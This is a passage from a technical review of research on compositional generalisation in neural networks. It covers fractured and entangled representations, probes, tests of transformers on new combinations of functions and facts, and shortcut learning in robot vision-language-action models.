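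Gradient descent may not be the main cause. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011) in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce fixed target pictures, and it produced much larger networks than the original breeding had. Aiming at a target may therefore matter more than the method of changing the weights. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, so later changes could build on it.

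Kumar and colleagues also see signs of fractured representations in language models. GPT-3, from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. Both results are weak evidence about the models' internal representations, because uneven answers could have other causes and the skull experiment shows that correct outputs do not prove a tidy representation.

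### Tests of the fractured-representation hypothesis

Do and colleagues, a separate research group, kept the bred network's sparse wiring but gave the remaining connections new random weights. With suitable settings, gradient descent then produced partly compositional features, many of them symmetric, so part of the original difference comes from the wiring. They also took a dense network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others. This cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more regular. Three standard pruning methods did not have this effect.

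To score the results, they changed each remaining weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that pass this check. It measures composition imperfectly, because a weight that barely affects the picture would also pass.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, two of the hypothesis's original authors, tested whether tidy insides help a network keep what it has learned. In a simple example, they built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of x as

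|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The hand-built network was trained only on positive x, while the slope changed gradually from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times. When it was then tested on negative x, it had forgotten much less than networks that had learned the same function by gradient descent. It lost this advantage with a sawtooth pattern, which did not fit its built-in symmetry.

Picbreeder networks showed the same pattern. They forgot less than trained networks when learning four changes that suited their structure, such as opening the skull's mouth, but not when learning an arbitrary change, an X painted on one side. Adding spare units to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more. In an ordinary network, rewarding left-right symmetry in the hidden units before the test reduced forgetting of a butterfly by 47%, while rewarding the wrong symmetry increased it. These controls make it less likely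 that the Picbreeder networks' small size or unusual origin fully explains the difference in forgetting.

The test is better at detecting entanglement than fracture. Suppose a network used completely separate weights for positive and negative x. It would be fractured, since it would represent the symmetry twice. But it would get a perfect score, because training on positive x could not change its answers for negative x.

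Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, come closer to testing new combinations. During training, they penalised a network if a small second network could not compress and reconstruct its internal activity. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular hidden units. They then trained transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, where arithmetic wraps around after 96, and tested them on pairs left out of training, which were new combinations of familiar numbers.

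With weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, the transformers typically needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the new pairs. The best version of the penalty cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, it cut the typical number of steps from 1,255,000 to 11,000, although two of the eight runs did not succeed within the limit.

This is the strongest link so far between regular internal activity and generalisation to new combinations, but it concerns speed, since the transformers trained without the penalty also generalised eventually. In one setup, even a second network with fixed random weights cut the time to about a third. So some of the benefit may come from limiting how much the activity can vary, rather than from teaching the transformer a particular regularity.

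Sheppard and colleagues also caution that a representation can be hard to interpret without being bad. They cite *Neural networks are already clean* (Cammarata, 2026), which suggests that representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

### Entanglement and superposition

In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Single units then respond to several unrelated things, so superposition can be mistaken for entanglement.

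Suppose a layer represents three properties with only two numbers. It adds (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for round and (−0.5, −0.87) for striped, so a red, round object has the code (0.5, 0.87). Each property adds the same vector whatever the others are, so the features are composable even though they share dimensions.

The next layer can detect red by checking whether the first number is above 0.25. This works for seven of the eight possible objects but fails for the one that is red, round and striped, because its three vectors cancel out to (0, 0), the same code as an object with none of these properties. This is an instance of the limit on dimensions that Uselis and colleagues proved. Superposition works best when few features are active at once.

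Superposition and entanglement can each occur without the other. For example, a unit that responds only to red squares is entangled even if it has a dimension to itself. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, do not assume that units with several unrelated meanings are a sign of such circuitry.

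According to *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, most work on extracting features from networks uses some form of *sparse autoencoder*. This tool describes a layer's activity with as few active features as possible, which can hide whether the network uses separate factors or whole combinations. For an image of one red circle, a list with separate entries for colours and shapes needs two active features, but a list of combinations needs only one. For a scene with three colours and three shapes in all nine pairings, separate entries need six active features and combinations need nine. The sparser description therefore depends on the image and may not match the one the network uses.

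### Why a probe's success does not show use

A probe can likewise find a feature that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network represents an object with two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, and its last layer gives colour a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 0. A probe that reads the second number will identify the shape every time, but changing that number has no effect on the network's answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found a real case in networks they trained on two-part pictures. The probe was highly accurate, while the network scored 0% on pictures whose parts conflicted.

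A successful probe may not show that training built the feature. The pixels already contain information about an object's shape, and some of it can pass through layers that never learned to extract it. Researchers need a baseline, such as the same probe on an untrained network. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the network could store it in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can read.

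Retraining the last layer has the same limits, because the new layer is a linear probe. Its balanced training data also include combinations that were rare or missing before, such as waterbirds on land. Successful retraining therefore shows that a classifier can find the feature when it has examples of every combination, but not that the feature keeps its meaning in new combinations. Uselis and colleagues studied networks whose factors were decodable but not yet factored, which shows that the first can be true without the second.

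To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the network's answer changes. Even this test needs care, because changing one feature can affect several concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that features that seemed to respond to only one concept often affected many when researchers changed them. Probes can still serve as a warning sign. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, reports that a probe-based measure of entanglement reliably signalled harmful reliance on shortcuts.

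### What would settle the matter

A better experiment would keep some combinations out of both stages of training. Suppose a network first trains on red squares, blue squares and green circles. Researchers then retrain only its last layer, using red and green objects that are equally often squares and circles. Colour no longer predicts shape in this second set. The important test is blue circles, which appear in neither stage:

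| New images of red and green objects | Blue circles | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | The shape feature is composable, and the original last layer did not use it properly |
| right | wrong | Shape is decodable, but its code depends on colour |
| wrong | wrong | The shape feature is missing, too weak, or not linearly readable |

Researchers could test whether training destroyed a feature or never built it by saving copies of the network at intervals during training and retraining the last layer of each. A destroyed feature would be readable in earlier copies but not in later ones. They could also replace the shape part of the network's internal code for a red square with the shape part for a red circle. If the original network's answer stayed the same, the network was not using the shape feature.

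Testing the fractured-representation hypothesis requires a different comparison, between networks that are equally accurate on combinations included in training but differ in how regular their internal representations are. If the hypothesis is right, the more regular networks should do better on combinations left out of every network's training. In both experiments, the networks should start from random weights, because a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have the composable feature.

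## Does success on unseen combinations show composition?

A network can handle an unseen red circle correctly without combining "red" and "circle", because partial matches to stored examples can give the same answer. In tests where a network applies several functions in a row, two different sequences can also have the same overall effect, so the network may have learned the effect of an unseen test sequence from a different sequence in training.

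In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour, Yuan and Jensen call this *composition equivalence*. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, then tested them on new sequences of the same functions. *Direct* models learned only from the final output, while *step-by-step* models also learned to write out the result of each function.

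### When different sequences do the same thing

Three of the functions are enough to show the problem. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, filter keeps only the vowels, and mode returns the most common letter, or the alphabetically first one in a tie. These are the results for the word "kitten":

| Order of functions | Result |
|---|---|
| filter, sort, mode | e |
| filter, mode, sort | e |
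| sort, filter, mode | e |
| mode, filter, sort | nothing |
| mode, sort, filter | nothing |
| sort, mode, filter | nothing |

Sorting doesn't change the result, so the six sequences compute only two functions. One returns the most common vowel. The other returns the most common letter if it is a vowel, and otherwise nothing. If training includes the first two sequences in the table, a direct model can learn "return the most common vowel" as a single function. It can then pass a test on the third sequence without having learned sort, filter and mode separately. The two functions also often agree. For example, all six sequences return "a" for "banana".

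To remove these equivalences, the researchers used six random tables that replace each letter with another. Different sequences of these tables have different overall effects, and the researchers found no duplicates when they checked 1,000 strings. Direct models scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six.

When the researchers added a seventh function that does nothing, direct models became almost perfect. The extra function can go in seven places in a sequence of six tables, and all seven versions have the same effect. When a random 80% of the sequences are used for training, the training set contains on average 4.8 of the six equivalents of each held-out sequence. Pruthi and colleagues found that direct models needed four or five, so a random split provides roughly enough. Learning to ignore a symbol that does nothing is a correct generalisation, but it doesn't require the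 model to combine functions.

With the string functions, equivalence is a matter of degree. The researchers grouped sequences whose outputs matched on some minimum share of 1,000 strings. They then varied how many of the test sequences had an equivalent in training:

| Outputs that must match to count as equivalent | Accuracy, none shared | Accuracy, all shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
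| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The 1% threshold is the strictest, because even a weak overlap keeps two sequences on the same side of the split. With a 95% threshold, a tester would find 84% accuracy on supposedly new functions, although many partly overlap with training functions.

In this comparison, sequences in the same group often end with the same functions, so holding out a group may also hold out a particular ending. The letter tables don't have this problem, so their 0% is the cleaner result.

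The letter-table result doesn't show that training on final outputs can never produce composition, since Redhardt's student networks succeeded that way. The letter-table models trained on 24 to 576 sequences, fewer than the student networks needed for the larger task families. The order of steps also matters for letter tables but not for Redhardt's modules.

### Functions in unfamiliar positions

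A model can also fail because a function appears in unfamiliar places. Pruthi and colleagues call this a *module coverage shift*. For each position in the sequence, they add up the following over all the functions:

share in test × ln(share in test / share in training).

They then average over positions. For example, a function that comes first in 1/6 of the test set but only 1/60 of the training set adds (1/6) × ln 10, or 0.38, to the shift at that position. The shift is zero when every function has the same share in both sets, and infinite if a function appears in a position only in the test. They measure neighbouring pairs of functions in a similar way. These measures turn all-or-nothing conditions such as connected support into a matter of degree.

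Accuracy fell steadily as the position shift grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. Part of this fall came from a loss of training variety, because skewing the positions also reduced the number of different training sequences from 360 to as few as 50. The researchers therefore trained other models on equally few sequences without skewing the positions. After accounting for the number of sequences, the effect of the shift was smaller but still clear for the string functions, and the shift explained nearly all of the fall for the letter tables.

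Step-by-step models were more robust. They were almost perfect on new sequences of the length they had trained on, with or without equivalences. They did well on other lengths only when these were close to the training length. Shorter sequences contained more of the do-nothing function, which changed where the other functions appeared.

Equivalences also affected the step-by-step models. With the string functions, these models often gave the right final answer after writing wrong intermediate results, whereas with the letter tables, the final answer was right exactly as often as the whole written solution. A test that marks only final answers can therefore overstate how much a model relies on the steps it writes.

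### A case study with computer programs

To look for the same effect in a larger model, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the output of computer programs. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, which contains several solutions to each programming problem. They chose nine problems with six solutions each. They included four of the six solutions in the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine of the problems, and kept the total amount of data the same.

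Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially as the training data covered more of the nine problems, but only slightly when the data covered none of them. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not simply linking names to outputs.

The researchers do not claim equivalence is the only cause. Some solutions used different libraries, and they could not control the length or order of the steps as they had with strings. They also assumed that Llama3-8B had not previously been trained to predict program outputs, and performance on a few functions improved even without an equivalent in the fine-tuning data. The experiment is good evidence that related solutions can inflate a test score, but much weaker evidence about whether the model can compose functions when no related solution is available.

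### Right answers from wrong steps

Researchers had already suspected language models of this kind of matching. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They broke each task into a graph of small steps. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones.

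The partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data more often than those behind wrong answers. For four-digit by two-digit multiplications, which were absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one wrong step. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched pieces of familiar calculations instead of following the whole procedure. Part of an answer may need very little calculation. For instance, if one number ends in 7 and the other in 9, their product ends in 3.

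They also proved that small errors accumulate over many steps. If each of n independent steps is right with probability 0.99, all of them are right with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 steps. The proof assumes that a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. That assumption fits the 82.3% figure poorly, since models can apparently recall an answer that their written steps do not support.

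The 2023 evidence for matching is only a correlation, because the researchers had no access to the models' internal activity. Many of their hardest tests also used longer or wider calculations, so those tests do not isolate the effect of combining familiar steps in new ways. The failures on multiplication are not a permanent limit either, since a transformer has learned the task through implicit chain of thought, a method that moves written reasoning steps into a network's internal states. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined this model and found that it had learned to connect the distant digits needed for the answer, which standard training does not encourage.

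### Swapping parts that behave alike

"Pattern matching" is a vague explanation unless it predicts in advance which answers a model will get right. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give it a precise definition. Suppose that a model learns from questions about people, and no question names the person in the middle:

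| Question | Answer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's mother's birthplace | Leeds | training |
| Ben's aunt's birthplace | Leeds | training |
| Ann's mother's job | nurse | training |
| Ben's aunt's job | ? | test |

"Ann's mother" and "Ben's aunt" have the same answer to the one question they share. If the model treats them as interchangeable, it can answer "nurse". Two fragments are *functionally equivalent* if they give the same result in at least k shared contexts and never give different results in training. The *coverage* of a training set contains every input that can be reached from a training example by swapping functionally equivalent fragments.

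Suppose the same woman is also Dan's boss, but the only training question that uses this description is about her salary, and no other training question is about salary. The model then has nothing to connect "Dan's boss" with "Ann's mother", so a question about the job of Dan's boss lies outside the coverage.

A single match is weak evidence, because two different people may both come from Leeds. In the researchers' main task, each input has three symbols, and two random functions determine the answer:

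hidden value = f₁(x₁, x₂), answer = f₂(hidden value, x₃).

With 50 possible symbols, two fragments share a hidden value about 2% of the time. Fragments with different values agree in any one context by chance, also about 2% of the time. Fragments that agree in one context therefore share a value only about half the time, compared with about 98% for fragments that agree in two.

This helps explain the results when Chang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on the task. With 5,000 training examples, every ordinary test question fell within the coverage if one shared context counted as enough evidence, but in practice the network needed more. It learned inputs with many shared contexts sooner. Accuracy outside the coverage stayed at about 2%, the level of guessing, however long training lasted.

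Within the coverage, the network gave similar internal codes to fragments with the same hidden value, and experiments that changed these codes confirmed that the network used them. Pattern matching in this sense can therefore involve composition, because the code for a hidden value keeps its meaning whichever fragment produced it, and a later step uses that code to find the answer. A network that scores at chance outside the coverage may still have such a code for familiar fragments.

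### How much data the swaps require

Chang and colleagues prove that a learner relying only on these swaps needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k),

where n is the number of symbols and k the number of shared contexts required.

A rough count gives the same exponent. If training includes a random share p of the n³ possible inputs, two fragments share about np² contexts. The chance that they share k contexts is roughly (np²)ᵏ. About n fragments lead to each hidden value, and to connect them all, each pair must be linked with a chance of about 1/n. Setting (np²)ᵏ equal to 1/n and solving for N = pn³ gives the formula.

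The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2. In experiments, it was 2.26 and stayed stable as the networks grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger networks did not noticeably reduce the growth in the data needed. Mamba, a sequence model with a different design, also had an exponent within the predicted range.

Doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as many examples but multiplies the number of possible inputs by eight. The share of combinations needed in training therefore falls as the task grows, as it did in Redhardt's experiments.

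### One value, two paths

The networks had much more trouble when x₂ affected the answer in two ways, by helping to determine the hidden value and by entering the second function directly:

answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃).

Two fragments with the same hidden value are now interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. Chang and colleagues found that the network formed separate codes for the same hidden value, depending on x₂, so these codes are entangled in the sense used for colour and shape.

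Networks did not fully learn this task in ordinary training, even when the data included almost every available combination. Increasing the network to 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference. After 36,000 passes through the data, one network reached 96% accuracy, but its codes still depended on x₂.

Training the network to write out the hidden value before the answer helped, but accuracy was still imperfect and the codes still partly depended on x₂. Written steps were more effective when each value had only one path to the answer. On a three-step task of this kind, they reduced the exponent for the required data from 2.58 to 1.76, close to the exponent for a two-step task with written steps.

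The difficulty may come from the random functions as much as from the two paths. In the plain two-step task with 50 symbols, each function is a table of 2,500 entries, so 5,000 entries cover all 125,000 inputs. When x₂ also enters the second function, that function alone needs 125,000 entries, as many as a table of the answers to every input. Composition then saves no space, so a bias towards simple solutions does not favour it. If the second function followed a simple rule such as addition, the two paths might matter much less.

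Chang and colleagues used random functions to exclude other ways of generalising, such as learning a general property of a function (for example, that the order of its inputs doesn't matter) or reusing the same operation at several steps. Their limits therefore apply only to swapping, and a language model that can also use such regularities may exceed them.

### Composition inside transformers

Some of the best evidence for real composition comes from a copying task. If a sequence contains A, B, C and later A, B, the correct continuation is C. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained small transformers on sequences in which a segment of 10 to 19 symbols appeared twice. They then tested the models on longer segments, with symbols that were equally frequent rather than skewed as in training.

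A network with one layer learned only which symbols were common. A network with two layers began in the same way, but after about 2,000 training steps it suddenly learned to copy and also did well on the new sequences. Its layers had divided the task:

1. The first layer added information about the previous symbol to each position, so the position of C also carried a record of B.
2. The second layer compared the current symbol, B, with these records, found the position of C and copied it.

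The second layer can use the first layer's output only if both represent symbols in a matching form. This match appeared when accuracy jumped. The match also depended on varied data. When all the repeated segments came from a pool of fewer than about 740, the network did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise the segments in a small pool.

Song and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in pretrained language models. They studied *induction heads*, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Removing 50 of these heads had little effect on two language tasks with ordinary names and labels. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names and labels, removing induction heads reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads did. One explanation is that the models can answer familiar prompts from memory and need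 composition only for unfamiliar ones. If so, a high score on familiar prompts would be weak evidence of composition, even for a model capable of it.

Induction heads also mattered on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solved in written steps. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters got 59% right. Its score fell to 1% when the researchers removed 250 induction heads, but only to 50% when they removed 250 random heads. The models may need to copy intermediate results from one step to the next.

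In several models, the attention heads passed information through a small part of the internal representation, about a twentieth of its dimensions in most of these models. When the researchers edited a quarter of the heads to use only this part, the models still copied fairly well. When they removed this part instead, accuracy fell sharply, so the models depend on it.

These experiments show that a transformer can build one rule from two reusable operations and apply it to new symbols, but not that it can apply any two functions in a new order. They therefore do not conflict with the 0% result on letter tables.

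### Facts that were never a second step

Questions that combine stored facts show the limits of composition more clearly. If a model has stored the facts that A's mother is B and that B was born in C, it can in principle answer where A's mother was born. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on many single facts, but used only some of them in two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions when their second fact had appeared in trained two-step questions, but failed when the second fact had appeared only by itself, even though it had learned both facts.

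To test whether the code for B keeps its meaning, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a code for B taken from a different fact. As training continued, the model's answer more often stayed the same after this replacement, and accuracy on new questions also rose. So the model learned a composable code for the person in the middle. The failure came from the upper layers. For a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers only have to pass it on and never learn to look it up.

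In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used a stricter test, in which the middle entity had never played that role in training. A standard transformer and one that ran its layers twice got at most 1.2% right. Zhang and Chen then designed three networks that also run their layers twice, but pass the middle entity to the second run as if it were a word in a new question. Two of the three ended with 96% to 100% accuracy when trained only on answers.

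The results were worse when training covered every word, as it does for language models. In the best design, accuracy rose to 78% on average but fell to 49% by the end of training. The network could still recall both facts, and in nearly every run it still found the right middle entity for most questions. Testing only at the end could therefore miss an ability that the network had earlier.

Running the same layers twice was enough in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but not in those of Zhang and Chen. The number of two-step training sentences per fact may explain the difference. Zhang and Chen used only two to four, and they cite other work that succeeded with about seven to thirteen.

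### What a test must exclude

Before success counts as composition, a test has to exclude easier ways of reaching the answer:

| Easier explanation | How to exclude it |
|---|---|
| The model has memorised the combination | Use invented facts or functions and control all the relevant training data |
| Training included another sequence with the same effect | Separate training and test by what the sequences do, including partial overlaps |
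| Similar training examples give the right answer | Choose test items for which the closest examples give a wrong answer |
| The model practised the second step with this middle value | Test values that never served as a middle value in training |
| The model ignores the steps it writes | Mark every step, then change one and check whether the answer changes with it |

The test should be as strict as the claim requires. A model that can answer new questions only when its training included practice with the second step is composing, but less generally than a model that can reuse any fact it has learned.

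For pretrained models, memorisation is the hardest explanation to exclude. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) points out that a model may have encountered the "unseen" combinations during pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. The failure might reflect how fine-tuning stores facts, so it does not show that the models cannot combine facts learned in pretraining.

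Another way is to put all the facts in the question. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three birth years and three statements, each linking two people born in the same year. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing. Larger models can do better on facts learned in training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions without written reasoning, on questions designed to limit shortcuts.

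Even on a carefully controlled test, a model's score may not reveal how it found its answers. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) examined a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in its internal activity first, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director did not appear. Across tasks, whether the intermediate result appeared was only weakly related to accuracy.

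Failing to find a readable middle value does not prove that a model uses a shortcut either. Khandelwal and Pavlick mainly used a method that translates internal activity into words, but the codes that Chang and colleagues found did not always correspond to words. A better test is to replace the code for one middle value with the code for another, because a model that composes should then give the answer that follows from the new value.

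## Do shortcuts block new combinations in large models and robots?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks or artificial data. Robots offer the clearest test of larger systems, because researchers can ask for a new combination of familiar actions and watch what the robot does. Many current robots run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network pretrained on images and text, then trained on recordings of robots to turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

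### Robot datasets that barely overlap

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, an open collection of more than a million robot recordings. They tested three policies (programs that choose a robot's actions) trained on it. When told to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from one part of the collection, all three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, which is a task found only in another part.

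The collection combines many smaller datasets recorded separately by different groups. The researchers used pretrained networks to compare the first image of each recording. Images within one dataset were far more alike than those in ordinary image collections, and different datasets hardly overlapped. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one dataset. The camera angle or background can therefore reveal a recording's dataset, which narrows down the task.

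Their argument uses *mutual information*, the number of bits that one factor reveals about another. Suppose two datasets of equal size share no tasks and no viewpoints, but tasks and viewpoints are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals which dataset a recording belongs to, which is exactly one bit. Dividing this by the average entropy of the two factors (their total uncertainty in bits) gives

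4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1, as in the grid with one shape per colour. With five equally common tasks and five equally common viewpoints in each, C is about 9.3 and the result is 0.30. The viewpoint still reveals one bit, but now it only narrows ten tasks down to five.

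Variety within each dataset therefore weakens the shortcut without removing it. Xing and colleagues give a second formula for overlapping datasets, an upper limit that falls to zero when both contain the same tasks and viewpoints. But the proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both. Suppose one dataset has 90% task A and 90% viewpoint 1, and the other has 90% task B and 90% viewpoint 2. The formula gives a limit of zero, even though the viewpoint predicts the task 82% of the time.

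The researchers tested the argument in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. One dataset paired a range of camera angles with certain object positions, and a second paired other angles with other positions. The test swapped these pairings. Policies failed completely when each range of angles was narrow or the two ranges were far apart, and began to succeed as the ranges widened or moved closer. Policies relied less on the viewpoint before they succeeded more often, so a policy can stop using the shortcut before it has learned the task. They chose the ranges to find where behaviour changed, so the results show the direction of the effect but not how common it is.

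More viewpoints can also make generalisation worse. When the researchers went from two viewpoints to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on the swapped pairs fell to zero.

On a real robot arm, they trained π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, to move one object filmed from the left and another filmed from the right. When they swapped the viewpoints, it succeeded on 20% of trials. After they added recordings of a third object filmed from both sides, success rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared, although the training data still included neither of the swapped pairs.

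The third object links the cells of the grid. If the codes are additive, then

object 2 from the left = object 2 from the right − object 3 from the right + object 3 from the left.

Uselis and colleagues' grids and Redhardt and colleagues' modules needed this same linking condition. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the extra recordings also gave the policy more data and the researchers ran only ten trials per condition.

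### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little

If the scene nearly always predicts the task, a policy can do well in training without using the instruction. *APT* (2026) gives a short proof. Let ε be the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the policy has the camera image. The instruction can't add more information about the action than this, so ignoring it raises the lowest achievable loss by at most ε. If the scene leaves two possible tasks and one has a probability of 99%, ε is 0.056, compared with 0.69 if they were equally likely.

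The proof shows that the penalty is small, but not that training will produce a policy that ignores language. *APT* bases that claim on the idea that gradient descent favours the simpler policy. The starvation account gives a similar prediction, because a policy that already predicts the actions well from the image gets little further training signal from the words.

*LA4VLA* (2026) notes that a single recording can contain thousands of pairs of images and actions but usually has only one instruction.

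Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal when a robot policy ignores its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without instructions and tested it on 24 simulated tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that policies carried out a scene's usual task even when the instruction specified a different one or was empty.

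When an instruction conflicts with a scene's usual task, a policy may complete neither the requested task nor the usual one. In one condition of *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a policy given such an instruction completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

### Familiar tasks in place of new ones

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) tested four VLAs on new combinations of familiar actions. They used released versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on LIBERO. In training, the wine bottle went on the rack or the cabinet, the bowl went on the cabinet, the plate or the stove, and the cream cheese went in the bowl. The test used five new pairs of object and destination, such as the wine bottle on the stove.

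Average success was between 88.8% and 97.4% on the familiar pairs but between 2.0% and 50.9% on the new ones. The researchers also recorded which task each robot completed when asked for a new pair:

| Model | Requested task | Familiar task with the same object | Familiar task with the same destination | Another familiar task | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 0.5% | 38.1% |
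| π0-FAST | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 33.7% |
| π0.5 | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 1.9% | 31.3% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the policies infer the task from the camera images and neglect the instruction. This can't be the whole explanation here. All the training tasks start from the same scene, and the policies usually carry out the one they are instructed to do, so they must use the words to some extent.

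Once the robot is holding an object, the image gives more information about where the object will go. In the training data, a wine bottle in the gripper always went to the rack or the cabinet. When π0.5 was told in one test to put the bottle on the stove, it picked up the bottle and put it on the rack.

π0 more often chose the right destination but the wrong object, which the contents of the gripper can't explain. Only the bowl ever went on the stove in training, so the word "stove" was enough to identify the whole task. This looks more like matching the instruction to a memorised combination. The averages also hide large differences between pairs. π0-FAST put the cream cheese on the plate in 88.0% of trials but managed no more than 7.3% on any other new pair.

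A second experiment reproduces the grid with one shape per colour, using cubes and plates in four colours. In the training recordings, each cube always goes on the plate of the same colour. After full fine-tuning, π0.5 got 100% on these four pairs and 8.4% on the other twelve, while GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, got 98.8% and 1.1%. A robot that picked up the right cube and chose a plate at random would succeed about 25% of the time. Both policies scored lower than this on the new pairs, which suggests that training on the familiar pairs biased them towards wrong choices. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 familiar trials and 9 of 60 new ones.

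The policy can fit these recordings without using the plate colour named in the instruction, so success on new pairs would have to come from pretraining. Some of that pretrained ability can survive fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the vision-language part of π0.5 through a small set of added weights, success on new pairs rose to 46.3%. The same method gave only 2.6% with GR00T.

### The object is found, but the arm goes elsewhere

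A robot may reach for the wrong place because it can't locate the object, or because something else determines where the arm goes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, 2026) separated these explanations in six VLAs. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

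They then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place required by the scene's usual task. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly requested object had been in training, and π0.5 usually did too. These three models do use the instruction, but to retrieve a remembered place.

To test whether the models could still locate objects by name, the researchers measured *attention*, which controls how much information one part of the input passes to another. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from its name to its new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5, but attention didn't follow the bottle in π0. This difference was already present after general robot training, before either model trained on LIBERO.

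Attention alone doesn't show that π0.5 uses the location, so Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the arm. One passes through the image, where the words help to pick out the object, and the other goes directly from the words to the actions. They counted trials in which the robot reached the moved object, leaving out places where a remembered position could also explain the result:

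| Route blocked in π0.5 | Moved object reached, of 200 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Directly from words to actions | 64 |

π0.5 therefore has a usable feature for the object's location, but the direct route often overrides it. Blocking the direct route hardly mattered in the original scenes, where the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. The two routes lead to the same place there, so ordinary tests hide the conflict. Even without the direct route, the robot missed the moved object in most trials, so the shortcut isn't the only problem.

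Neither cut helped π0 reach moved objects. It may lack the necessary feature, which would mean that two closely related models make the same mistake for different reasons. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) also found differences between models. Visual cues linked to the task pulled the action representation towards the shortcut in early layers, but only some models corrected this later.

### Robots with broader training

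The VLAs that failed on LIBERO's new pairs and moved objects were trained on only a small set of tasks in their final stage of training. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, provide evidence that broader training can overcome the problem. They trained a later Physical Intelligence model on recordings from many robots, videos of people and web data, and tested it without fine-tuning it for each task.

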